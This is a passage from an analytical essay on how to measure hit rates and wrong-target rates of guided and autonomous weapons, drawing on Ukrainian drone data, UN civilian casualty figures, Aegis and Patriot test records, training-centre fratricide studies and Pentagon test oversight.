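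Software that takes over the flight once the operator has confirmed a target could plausibly bring a large improvement in hit rates, because the drone can continue even if a hill or a jammer cuts the radio link. Some software can lock on from a kilometre away, well outside the 200 to 300 metre radius that portable Russian jammers protect.

The CSIS figures have no stated denominator, which could be launches, drones that reached the target area, or targets locked on. In the example above, drones without guidance software succeed 77% of the time once the operator has aimed them at the right target. Even without the invented numbers, leaving out the 37% of Jajcay's sorties lost to jamming and interference raises the success rate from 43% to 68% (43/63). If the lower CSIS figure is a share of launches and the higher one a share of lock-ons, the change of denominator could account for much of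 the gain. There is no sign that the interviewees mixed denominators, but a reader cannot rule it out.

If both figures count launches, the software has to be extremely good. In Jajcay's team, about 10 of every 53 drones that hit did not explode. With the same warheads, drones whose software prevented every crash, miss and loss to jamming would still succeed in only 81% (43/53) of launches. But the interviewees may have used a looser definition of success. CSIS says Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius", so they probably hit a tank but not necessarily its weakest point.

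The measured benefit of guidance also depends on which crews are compared. According to the same interviews, small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed in 10–15% of missions, while highly skilled operators reach 30–50%. If skilled crews received the guided drones first, comparing them with all other crews would overstate the software's benefit. This could have happened because guided drones were scarce. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it contracted that year.

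Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on the 70–80% hit rate for guided drones. Some of those companies sell guidance software, and people in one industry can all repeat the same estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than separate measurements. CSIS also reports that crews need one or two guided drones per target instead of eight or nine unguided ones. If each flight has a success rate of *p*, a crew needs 1/*p* flights on average for one success, so eight or nine flights correspond to a success rate of 11–13%, and one or two to at least 50%. These figures are consistent with the claimed hit rates, but they may come from the same people. A better test would be to assign guided and unguided drones at random to the same crews, in the same sector and weeks, and count every launch.

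None of these figures measures how well software chooses targets. A drone that flies itself to a vehicle is not an autonomous weapon under the US definition if a person selected the vehicle. If the operator mistakes a civilian van for a military one and the drone strikes it, the flight counts as a hit.

Guidance can still contribute to a wrong attack. The software might switch to a similar vehicle nearby, or the link might drop after lock-on and the operator could not call off the attack. The last kilometre takes 36 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour, which is long enough for a civilian to come into view.

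Developers are also working on software that selects targets. One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, was testing software that finds and tracks targets by itself, and another, ZIR System, has trained its software to recognise civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks. A claim about such software needs separate rates for choosing a legitimate target and for hitting the chosen one. If the software chose a legitimate target 90% of the time and hit whatever it chose 75% of the time, the 75% hit rate would combine the 67.5% of flights that hit a legitimate target with the 7.5% that hit a wrong one.

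### Civilian casualties from short-range drones

Better guidance can make targeting mistakes deadlier by raising the hit rate. Suppose that operators fly 1,000 sorties and mistakenly aim 20 of them at civilians. At a hit rate of 15%, three of those 20 would hit, compared with 15 at a hit rate of 75%. If misses count as catastrophic engagement errors, there are 20 errors in both cases, but the higher hit rate would result in about five times as many victims.

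The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU) verifies civilian casualties from short-range drones, including FPV drones and reusable drones that drop explosives. The annual figures come from HRMMU's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026). The monthly figures come from UN News' *‘Hunted’ by drones* (2026) for June, Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* for July and HRMMU's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) for October.

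| Period | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | 1,528 |
| 2025 | 577 | 3,288 |
| June 2026 | 89 | 588 |
| July 2026 | 111 | 710 |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 |

These drones killed or injured an average of 322 people a month in 2025 and 821 in July 2026, the highest monthly toll monitors had recorded for them. The true numbers are probably higher because monitors cannot reach every site. The coalition against Islamic State similarly missed many of the deaths it caused.

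These counts cannot be turned into a wrong-target rate, first because the number of sorties is unknown. Production figures are a poor substitute for sortie counts. The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukraine's output at 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025, and dividing this by the year's 3,865 casualties gives one casualty per 1,160 drones. But Russian attacks caused the vast majority of those casualties, while the production figure covers only Ukrainian drones. The calculation also assumes that every drone built was flown.

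Strike counts from the places under attack come closer to measuring exposure, but they are incomplete. *Russia used everything but nuclear weapons against civilians in Ukraine's Kherson Oblast* (Mukhina, 2026) reports up to 6,500 drone strikes a week on the region. That figure is a peak, not an average, and it presumably omits many drones that jamming brought down on the way.

Without exposure data, analysts also cannot tell whether a change in casualties comes from the operators' behaviour or from the amount of flying. Casualties in Kherson region from all weapons fell in October 2026, which HRMMU thinks may be partly due to a temporary local ceasefire. A ceasefire reduces casualties by reducing attacks, even if operators are no better at recognising civilians.

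Casualty figures also don't measure the number of attacks. HRMMU's *Deadly Drones* (2025) describes an attack on a bus carrying workers in Marhanets that killed 10 people and injured 57. Those 67 people were 12% of the 568 casualties the monitors had documented by the end of April 2025, from at least 237 attacks that killed or injured civilians in cars and buses in government-controlled areas. The monitors also saw attacks on civilian vehicles that hurt nobody, which belong in a count of wrong targets but don't appear in casualty figures.

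The largest obstacle is intent, because a deliberate attack on a civilian is a crime but not an unintended engagement. By Jajcay's definition of success, it would count as a hit on the intended target. The Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine found in *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity targeting civilian population through drone attacks* (2025) that Russian authorities had systematically coordinated actions, including recurrent drone attacks, to drive civilians from their homes. Russia denies deliberately targeting civilians, according to The Star's *Civilian casualties in Ukraine up sharply in 2025, UN monitor says* (2026).

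Some attacks were probably mistakes. Men made up about two-thirds of the civilians killed or injured by drones, compared with 50–55% for other weapons in Kherson region. *Deadly Drones* suggests that operators may have assumed that men were soldiers, although men may also have spent more time outdoors. Soldiers on both sides have used civilian cars, which makes such mistakes more likely but does not excuse them.

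Casualty counts alone can't establish how often drones hit civilians by mistake, because the rate also depends on the number of sorties and the share of hits that were mistakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that monitors confirm 1,000 attacks in which drones hit civilians. If the attackers flew 1 million sorties and 10% of those attacks were mistakes, the rate of mistaken hits is 100 in 1 million sorties, or 1 in 10,000. If they flew 100,000 sorties and 90% of the attacks were mistakes, the rate is 900 in 100,000, or about 1 in 111, which is 90 times as high.

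### What a flight log would need to record

*Deadly Drones* recommends that both armies systematically assess their drone attacks afterwards. To support a hit rate and a wrong-target rate, a log would need:

- every mission requested, and the reason for any refusal;
- every drone prepared and launched, with its software version;
- where and why each lost drone came down;
- the orders in force, including any that allowed attacks on everyone in an area;
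- whether a person or software selected the target, what they took it for, and the picture at that moment;
- when the link dropped, and whether anybody could still call off the attack;
- what the drone struck, and whether it exploded;
- what the target turned out to be, according to somebody outside the crew;
- the people and vehicles that the operator or software examined and left alone.

The outside assessment is necessary because the crew's own label may be false. A local official in Kherson region told the monitors that a drone had killed a 71-year-old man walking down a street, and that the attackers then posted a video claiming to have killed a Ukrainian soldier.

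The last item gives the relevant trials. Russian footage from Kherson shows operators scanning large areas before homing in on a car, which in some cases was apparently the first moving vehicle they saw. An operator who examines 50 civilian cars and attacks one has a much lower error rate than one who attacks the first car they see, but a log of strikes alone would show one wrong attack for each.

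Attacks by guided drones are especially hard to log. The explosion destroys the drone's stored data, and the crew's recording stops when the link drops, which may be just when the software is in control. A second drone can film the result, and CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes an attack in which follow-on drones confirmed the hit. When nobody films the result, the log should record it as unknown. If 100 lock-ons produce 60 confirmed hits, 20 confirmed misses and 20 unknown outcomes, leaving out the unknowns gives a hit rate of 75%, but the true rate could be between 60% and 80%.

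## Why peacetime testing and deployment supply few relevant trials

A drone operator in Ukraine may examine dozens of vehicles in a day and could wrongly attack any of them. An air defence weapon that guards a port in peacetime may run for months without having to make a comparable decision. A clean record from those months would be weak evidence of how the weapon would behave in a war, because it would contain few relevant trials.

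### What has to coincide

For a weapon that might shoot down the wrong aircraft, a fully relevant trial needs four things at the same time:

- a friendly, civilian or neutral aircraft within range;
- real ambiguity about what that aircraft is;
- a weapon that is free to fire;
- an enemy who is trying to deceive the weapon.

In peacetime, these weapons encounter many civilian aircraft but few of the other conditions that make a trial relevant. Most airliners follow known routes and respond to IFF interrogation, commanders keep launchers from firing, and nobody is sending false signals.

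A weapon can make the error without any deception, as when Patriot shot down the Tornado in 2003. But deception makes friendly signals less reliable. Once an enemy starts sending civilian codes, as Iranian military aircraft did in the 1980s, the weapon or its crew has to give those codes less weight, even when they come from real airliners. A record from a time when every civilian code was genuine does not cover that situation.

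Suppose a weapon spends 2,000 hours on watch in peacetime. Its radar forms 20,000 tracks, of which 200 are ambiguous, perhaps because an aircraft has a faulty transponder or has strayed from its route. The weapon is free to fire during two of those 200, and it makes no errors.

| What counts as a trial | Number | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Track | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Hour on watch | 2,000 | 0.15% |
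| Ambiguous track | 200 | 1.5% |
| Ambiguous track with the weapon free to fire | 2 | 78% |

The bound of 0.15% per hour is correct as long as relevant trials stay as rare as one per 1,000 hours. If a war brought one every hour, the same record would be compatible with about 0.78 errors an hour. If no enemy tried to deceive the weapon in either trial, the record contains no relevant trials for a claim about fighting a deceptive enemy, and the formula's upper limit rises from 78% to 100%.

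More time on watch lowers the bound only slowly. At one relevant trial per 1,000 hours, the weapon would need 29,000 hours, or 3.3 years, without an error to bring the bound down to 10%. Reaching 1% would take 34 years. Thirty-four weapons with the same software could reach 1% in one year, but only if their trials were independent, which is doubtful if they all monitor the same few air routes.

A commander could collect relevant trials faster by leaving the weapon free to fire all the time, which would make all 200 ambiguous tracks count. But if the true error rate were 1%, the weapon would on average attack two innocent aircraft in those 2,000 hours. Peacetime safety rules protect people by restricting when the weapon can fire, which also limits the number of relevant trials.

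### A century of Red Sea fighting

Even heavy fighting supplies few engagements compared with the number needed to support a strict reliability claim. Task & Purpose's *In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles* reports that the US Navy fired 220 air defence missiles in 15 months in the Red Sea. The article also cites an estimate by Bryan Clark, a retired Navy commander at the Hudson Institute think tank, that this was more than the Navy had used in all the years since the 1991 Gulf War.

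Supporting a claim of at most one error in 10,000 engagements takes about 30,000 engagements without an error. The Navy reported 380 engagements in those 15 months, so at that rate the task would take:

30,000/380 × 15 months = 1,184 months = about 99 years

The true figure is probably higher, since the 380 seem to be rounds fired, not separate engagements. If Clark is right, the Navy had fired fewer than 220 air defence missiles in the roughly 30 years before the Red Sea fighting, presumably not counting tests. At that rate, 30,000 would take more than 4,000 years.

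Combat engagements also come in bursts. The destroyer USS Carney shot down 15 drones and four cruise missiles in ten hours on 19 October 2023, and had 51 engagements during its deployment. If the Navy counted each target as one engagement, more than a third of the 51 came on one day, with the same crew and equipment. All these figures count engagements of any kind, whereas a claim about fratricide requires 30,000 engagements with friendly aircraft in range.

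Test firings cannot supply the missing trials. The Navy's SM-2 missile costs up to $2.5 million, so firing 30,000 of them could cost $75 billion, excluding the targets. The Army conducted five Patriot flight tests between November 2004 and November 2005, according to the Pentagon test office's fiscal 2005 entry on the system, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*. Patriot hit four of the six targets. In one of the failures, it fired an extra missile after wrongly registering that a launch had failed. The tests found real faults, but they probably provided no evidence about friendly aircraft because every target represented an enemy missile.

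### What tests of Aegis left out

A weapon can pass a realistic-looking test without ever having to hold its fire. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) assessed how the Pentagon had tested six weapons, including Aegis. It was published in July, three weeks after the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, but its field work had ended in March, so the shootdown did not influence what the auditors looked for.

The Navy had tested Aegis at sea on cruisers of the same class as the Vincennes, and the crews in those tests could work out roughly when an attack would come, from where and by what. Notices gave the time of a test to within six to eight hours and listed the types of aircraft that would launch the target drones. Safety rules and the shape of the range limited the drones' approach to a predictable sector. Before tests with electronic countermeasures, aircraft dropped chaff (strips that confuse radar)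 and left the area, which also warned the crew.

Sending those aircraft away was sensible, but it also removed friendly aircraft from the sector where the ship was about to fire. If only targets remain in the sector, a crew or computer that fires at everything it sees can score very well. GAO's published findings mostly concern whether Aegis could hit hostile targets. GAO concluded that the lack of stress in the tests biased the results in Aegis's favour, and the bias was presumably worse for fratricide.

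Navy testers replied that the warnings were irrelevant because Aegis can operate automatically. This is partly right, since the software doesn't benefit from knowing when a drone will arrive. But people still choose the settings, and a crew that knows the sector and the threat can choose better ones. The reply also doesn't address the absence of friendly aircraft from the tests, which matters just as much for an automatic system.

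The Navy ran too few tests in any one scenario to give statistically valid results. Its testers argued that they would never have enough missiles and targets to cover every scenario, and that setting numerical standards for effectiveness was therefore pointless. GAO accepted this as a reason for the weak statistics but not for the missing standards. A standard such as "fewer than 1 error in 100" is useful even when nobody can prove that a system meets it, because it shows how far short the evidence falls.

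To supplement trials at sea, the Navy ran Aegis against simulated attacks at a land site in Moorestown, New Jersey. GAO compared the results with those at sea and found that, for engaging targets, they did not have the "excellent correlation" that the Pentagon's test office had reported to Congress. The success rates are classified, so the size of the gap is not publicly known.

The other five weapons had related problems. In one test of the infrared Maverick missile, 14 of the 17 vehicles were armoured, although Air Force intelligence considered formations with more trucks than tanks equally likely. As in the Lavender section's tables, a high share of proper targets makes any seeker look more discriminating. Tomahawk cruise missiles flew only routes that engineers had already checked, using ground images the engineers knew would work. Chelimsky (1988), in *Weapons Testing*, told Congress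 that in some tests the weapon had succeeded but its mission had failed.

### The warnings about Patriot

Tests and exercises exposed both faults that contributed to Patriot's shootdown of the Tornado. According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had shown that the software misclassified aircraft. Software upgrades did not fully correct this, and the information did not reach the crews' training or procedures. The Defense Science Board wrote that encrypted IFF had performed poorly in "many training exercises", and was puzzled that there had never been enough support to fix the fault properly.

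People in the programme assumed that operators would catch the software's mistakes, but nobody tested this before the war. A test would have been fairly easy, since it only required showing crews some misclassified aircraft and counting how many they saved. After 1991 the units had also come to value reacting quickly and trusting the system, so their crews were poorly prepared to catch its mistakes.

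These warnings show that small peacetime tests are much better at disproving a strict reliability claim than at proving one. Suppose a manufacturer claims one error in 10,000 encounters, and testers stage 20. Twenty correct decisions would leave an upper bound of 14% on the error rate, which hardly supports the claim. But if the claim were true, the chance of seeing even one error in 20 encounters would be only 0.2%, so a single error would be strong evidence against it. Ignoring failures in these tests is therefore an especially serious mistake.

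In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software, which was meant partly to correct faults that the war had exposed. Hawley, who took part as an evaluator, reports that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. He gives no rate, and one would have been hard to interpret because the crews had not reached their training goals, so some of the errors may have come from the training rather than the software. Even so, the request to release the software mostly left out the problems with human performance. Army testers classed soldiers' performance as a support issue rather than part of system performance, so a crew's mistake might not affect the system's score.

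### Friendly fire in laser battles

Large exercises come closest to supplying all four conditions. At the Army's National Training Center in the California desert, visiting battalions fight a resident force that plays the enemy. Vehicles on both sides fire lasers instead of shells, sensors register the hits, and a computer matches each hit, where possible, with the vehicle that fired. Friendly forces are within range, everyone is free to fire, and the opponents are trying to win.

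In a study for the research organisation RAND, Goldsmith (1986), in *Applying the National Training Center Experience*, searched the records of 83 battles and found 18 vehicles that their own side had killed. The number of kills that the computer had matched to a shooter was not available, so he estimated it. A battalion typically lost about 40 vehicles in a battle, and the computer identified the shooter in at most 60% of cases, or 24:

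18/(83 × 24) = 0.9%

If it identified only 20% of shooters, the same 18 kills would be 2.7%. Goldsmith therefore put friendly fire at 1–3% of vehicle losses. Human observers in 40 later battles attributed 2.5% of losses to friendly fire, which supports the estimate. Artillery was a greater danger to its own side. Between 3% and 4% of its fire missions landed on friendly forces and 33% landed on or near the enemy, a ratio of about one to ten.

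Other studies of American training centres produced very different percentages, mostly because they counted different things. Steinweg, in *Piercing the Fog of War Surrounding Fratricide*, collected several:

| Setting | What is counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| National Training Center (Goldsmith) | Friendly vehicle losses caused by own side | 1–3% |
| National Training Center (Steinweg) | Shots aimed at own side | 11% |
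| Joint Readiness Training Center (Steinweg) | Friendly casualties caused by own side | 7% |
| 1991 Gulf War (Steinweg) | Friendly casualties caused by own side | 17% |

The share of shots fired at friends is the most useful of these measures for a weapon, because its denominator is the weapon's own activity. It ranged from 5.6% when units defended an area to 25.4% in planned attacks. Steinweg converts the average into 11 shots at friends for every 89 at the enemy and treats this as a ratio of casualties, which is valid only if both kinds of shot are equally likely to hit.

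Friendly fire's share of losses again depends heavily on the enemy. It accounted for 77% of American combat vehicle losses in the Gulf War, compared with 1–3% of losses in the desert exercises, where the resident opposing force was much better than the Iraqi army at destroying vehicles.

In nine of the 18 kills, a crew mistook a whole friendly unit for an enemy one, and in six it shot an isolated friendly vehicle with no enemy nearby. Only three happened close to enemy vehicles. A fratricide test that staged only friendly vehicles mixed with enemy ones would have missed the circumstances of the other 15.

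Kills were also more frequent in night attacks, which made up 11 of the 83 battles but accounted for 8 of the 18 kills. That is 0.73 kills per battle, compared with 0.14 in all the others. If half of the battles had been night attacks, the average would have risen from 0.22 to 0.43 at the same rates. Goldsmith warned that the overall frequency could mislead if real wars involved more night fighting than the exercises did.

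The exercises also left out some dangers. Battalions usually fought alone, so the records contain little about mistakes at the boundary between two of them. Smoke and dust could block a laser while a gunner's thermal sight still showed a target, so some errors that real shells would have revealed went unrecorded. Participants also did not fear dying, though that matters less for software than for people. Software tested in these exercises would still face only the tricks that American trainers had thought of.

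### Recording what a weapon would have fired at

The owners of an autonomous weapon can gain exposure without endangering anyone by running it with the launchers disconnected and logging every decision to fire. In the invented peacetime record, this would turn all 200 ambiguous tracks into trials of the software. If the software decided to fire at none of them, the upper bound would fall from 78% to 1.5%.

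This assumes that the software behaves the same way whether or not it can launch. The owners can ensure that by hiding the disconnection from the software, but they can't easily hide it from a supervisor, who may approve or veto shots more casually when nothing will launch. Such a log is therefore better evidence about the software alone than about the software and its supervisor together.

Someone also has to identify each object. Airline schedules and transponder records make this fairly easy for civil aircraft, but it is much harder for a small drone or a car. The trials may not be independent either. If the 200 tracks came from 20 aircraft that each flew past ten times with the same faulty transponder, they could count as few as 20 trials, and the bound would then be 14%.

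A disconnected weapon also produces none of the effects of firing. There is no debris for the radar to mistake for new missiles, and no pilot takes evasive action that makes a friendly jet look hostile. The log can show how often a first mistake would occur, but it is poor evidence about what would follow, such as the Gettysburg's second shot.

The greatest weakness of peacetime trials is that they have no enemy. Taking the weapon into a real war, with the software running but still unable to fire, would largely solve this. If the software had been running on the USS Gettysburg on the night of 22 December 2024, that night would have supplied two or three excellent trials, with friendly jets in range, broken IFF and a real enemy firing missiles. The owners would still have to assume that the enemy was trying to deceive this particular software, which is unlikely because an enemy has little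 reason to study a weapon that has never shot at anyone.

### Near misses and staged encounters

Misidentifications that end before a shot are more common than wrong shots, so they give an earlier warning. Suppose that the software labels 20 of the 200 ambiguous aircraft hostile but corrects itself each time before it would have fired. The expected rate of wrong shots is:

misidentifications per track × chance that a misidentification leads to a shot

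The peacetime record gives a fair estimate of the first factor, the share of ambiguous aircraft that the weapon misidentifies, at 1 in 10. It gives a much weaker estimate of the second, the share of misidentifications that lead to a shot, because no shots in 20 chances leaves an upper bound of 14%. Forecasting errors from near misses assumes that this second share will stay the same in war. It may well rise, because a crew that expects a missile to hit it, as the Patriot crew did when it shot down the Tornado, will not wait for the software to correct the error. If half of the misidentifications led to shots in wartime, the weapon would attack 1 in 20 ambiguous aircraft, despite having attacked none in peacetime.

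Near misses also need checking one by one. Goldsmith's records contained 77 friendly-fire incidents, but only 18 were kills. He suspected that many of the near misses were false, because a laser aimed at an enemy could pass close to a friendly vehicle. Counting all 77 as errors would have given a total more than four times as high as counting only the kills.

Testers can stage ambiguous encounters when they need them. After Flight 655, Fogarty wanted some target drones to fly like airliners. In 2005 the Pentagon's test office asked for more Patriot simulators that could present realistic numbers of targets "including friendly aircraft", and for tests during large exercises with many types of aircraft. At ten encounters a day, testers would need 300 days to run the 3,000 trials that support a claim of fewer than 1 error in 1,000. That would be expensive but possible. At the rate in the invented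 peacetime record, 3,000 relevant trials would take 342 years.

The result applies only to encounters like the staged ones. Testers have to guess which situations will confuse the weapon, and the 15 kills with no enemy nearby suggest they could easily guess wrong. A simulator can run millions of encounters, but using one adds the assumption that its radar returns resemble real ones, and that assumption failed at Moorestown. GAO has recommended that Pentagon policy require repeated testing with digital twins, which are computer models of a particular system. Testers would need to compare the twins' results regularly with live tests before adding them to a weapon's record.

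Developers should not see the encounters in advance. If they do, they can adjust the software until it passes, much as Tomahawk's engineers chose routes they knew would work.

### What a software update does to the record

Every method of gaining exposure takes time, and the software may change before there is enough exposure. In the invented record, 200 ambiguous tracks take 2,000 hours, or 83 days. If the manufacturer updates the software every three months, each version will encounter only about 219 ambiguous tracks before the next one replaces it. If a version made no errors on those tracks, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 1.4%, and the bound for the next version would start again at 100%.

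Pooling four years of clean records from 16 versions would give about 3,500 tracks and a bound below 0.1%. Pooling may be legitimate across an update such as a map display correction, but retraining a neural network may change the weapon's response to almost anything.

The Navy relied on this kind of carry-over for Aegis. Its new destroyers were to carry the SPY-1D radar, and the decision to move towards full production rested partly on tests of two earlier versions. The SPY-1D itself had been tested only on land, and only for detection and tracking, with one radar face instead of four and computer programs that were not final. GAO rejected the inference because, although the radars were similar, it found that results on land had not predicted results at sea even for the earliest version.

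Replaying old recordings through new software is a faster check. If version 4.2 makes the same decisions as version 4.1 on all 200 recorded tracks, there is some reason to apply the old evidence to the new version. This assumes that the new version would have received the same data. An update that changes where the radar points, or for how long, breaks that assumption, because the recordings contain only the data collected under the old version.

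Replay can also create false confidence after a repair. Suppose version 4.1 would have fired at one friendly jet among the 200. Engineers correct the fault and replay the recordings, and version 4.2 fires at none. This confirms that they fixed that case, but it does not count as 200 new trials without an error, because they used the error in these recordings to write version 4.2. They need tracks they have not seen. Patriot's 2006 test was more informative because it tried new software on new encounters, and similar errors returned.

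### Who keeps the record

Peacetime supplies few relevant trials, so much of the evidence has to come from monitoring weapons after the military fields them. GAO's October 2026 survey of ten Pentagon AI projects suggests that this monitoring may not happen reliably. Eisner reported that three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, and that six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use. The Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February and was unlikely to fill the others.

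Some of the projects were at an early stage, when not knowing is more excusable. Ten is also a small sample of more than 300 projects. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, three in ten would be consistent with anywhere from 7% to 65% of all the projects. But any weapon among those three could be used in war, under conditions that peacetime lacks, without leaving a usable count of its errors or exposure.

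Independent testing has shrunk too. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office cut by more than half. Congress had created the office in 1983 because it doubted that weapons tests were realistic. Hegseth argued that the office did redundant work and slowed weapons delivery, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. A year later, GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The office had 173 weapon programmes on its list in 2025, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026). By February 2026 the list included just 15 from the Pentagon's fast-track route for new weapons, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its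 own oversight* (2026).

Hegseth's side has some merit, since faster fielding brings real exposure sooner and the test office did not guarantee good evidence even before the cuts. In the mid-1980s, when it was generally short of staff, the office gave Congress incomplete or inaccurate statements that consistently made the weapons GAO reviewed look better than the facts warranted. But early exposure is useful for a reliability claim only if somebody records it and somebody outside the programme can check the count.

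Test results have become harder to check. By August 2026, the Pentagon's test office had removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The office's annual reports had disclosed Patriot's failed flight tests and the reclassified nut plates on the F-35.
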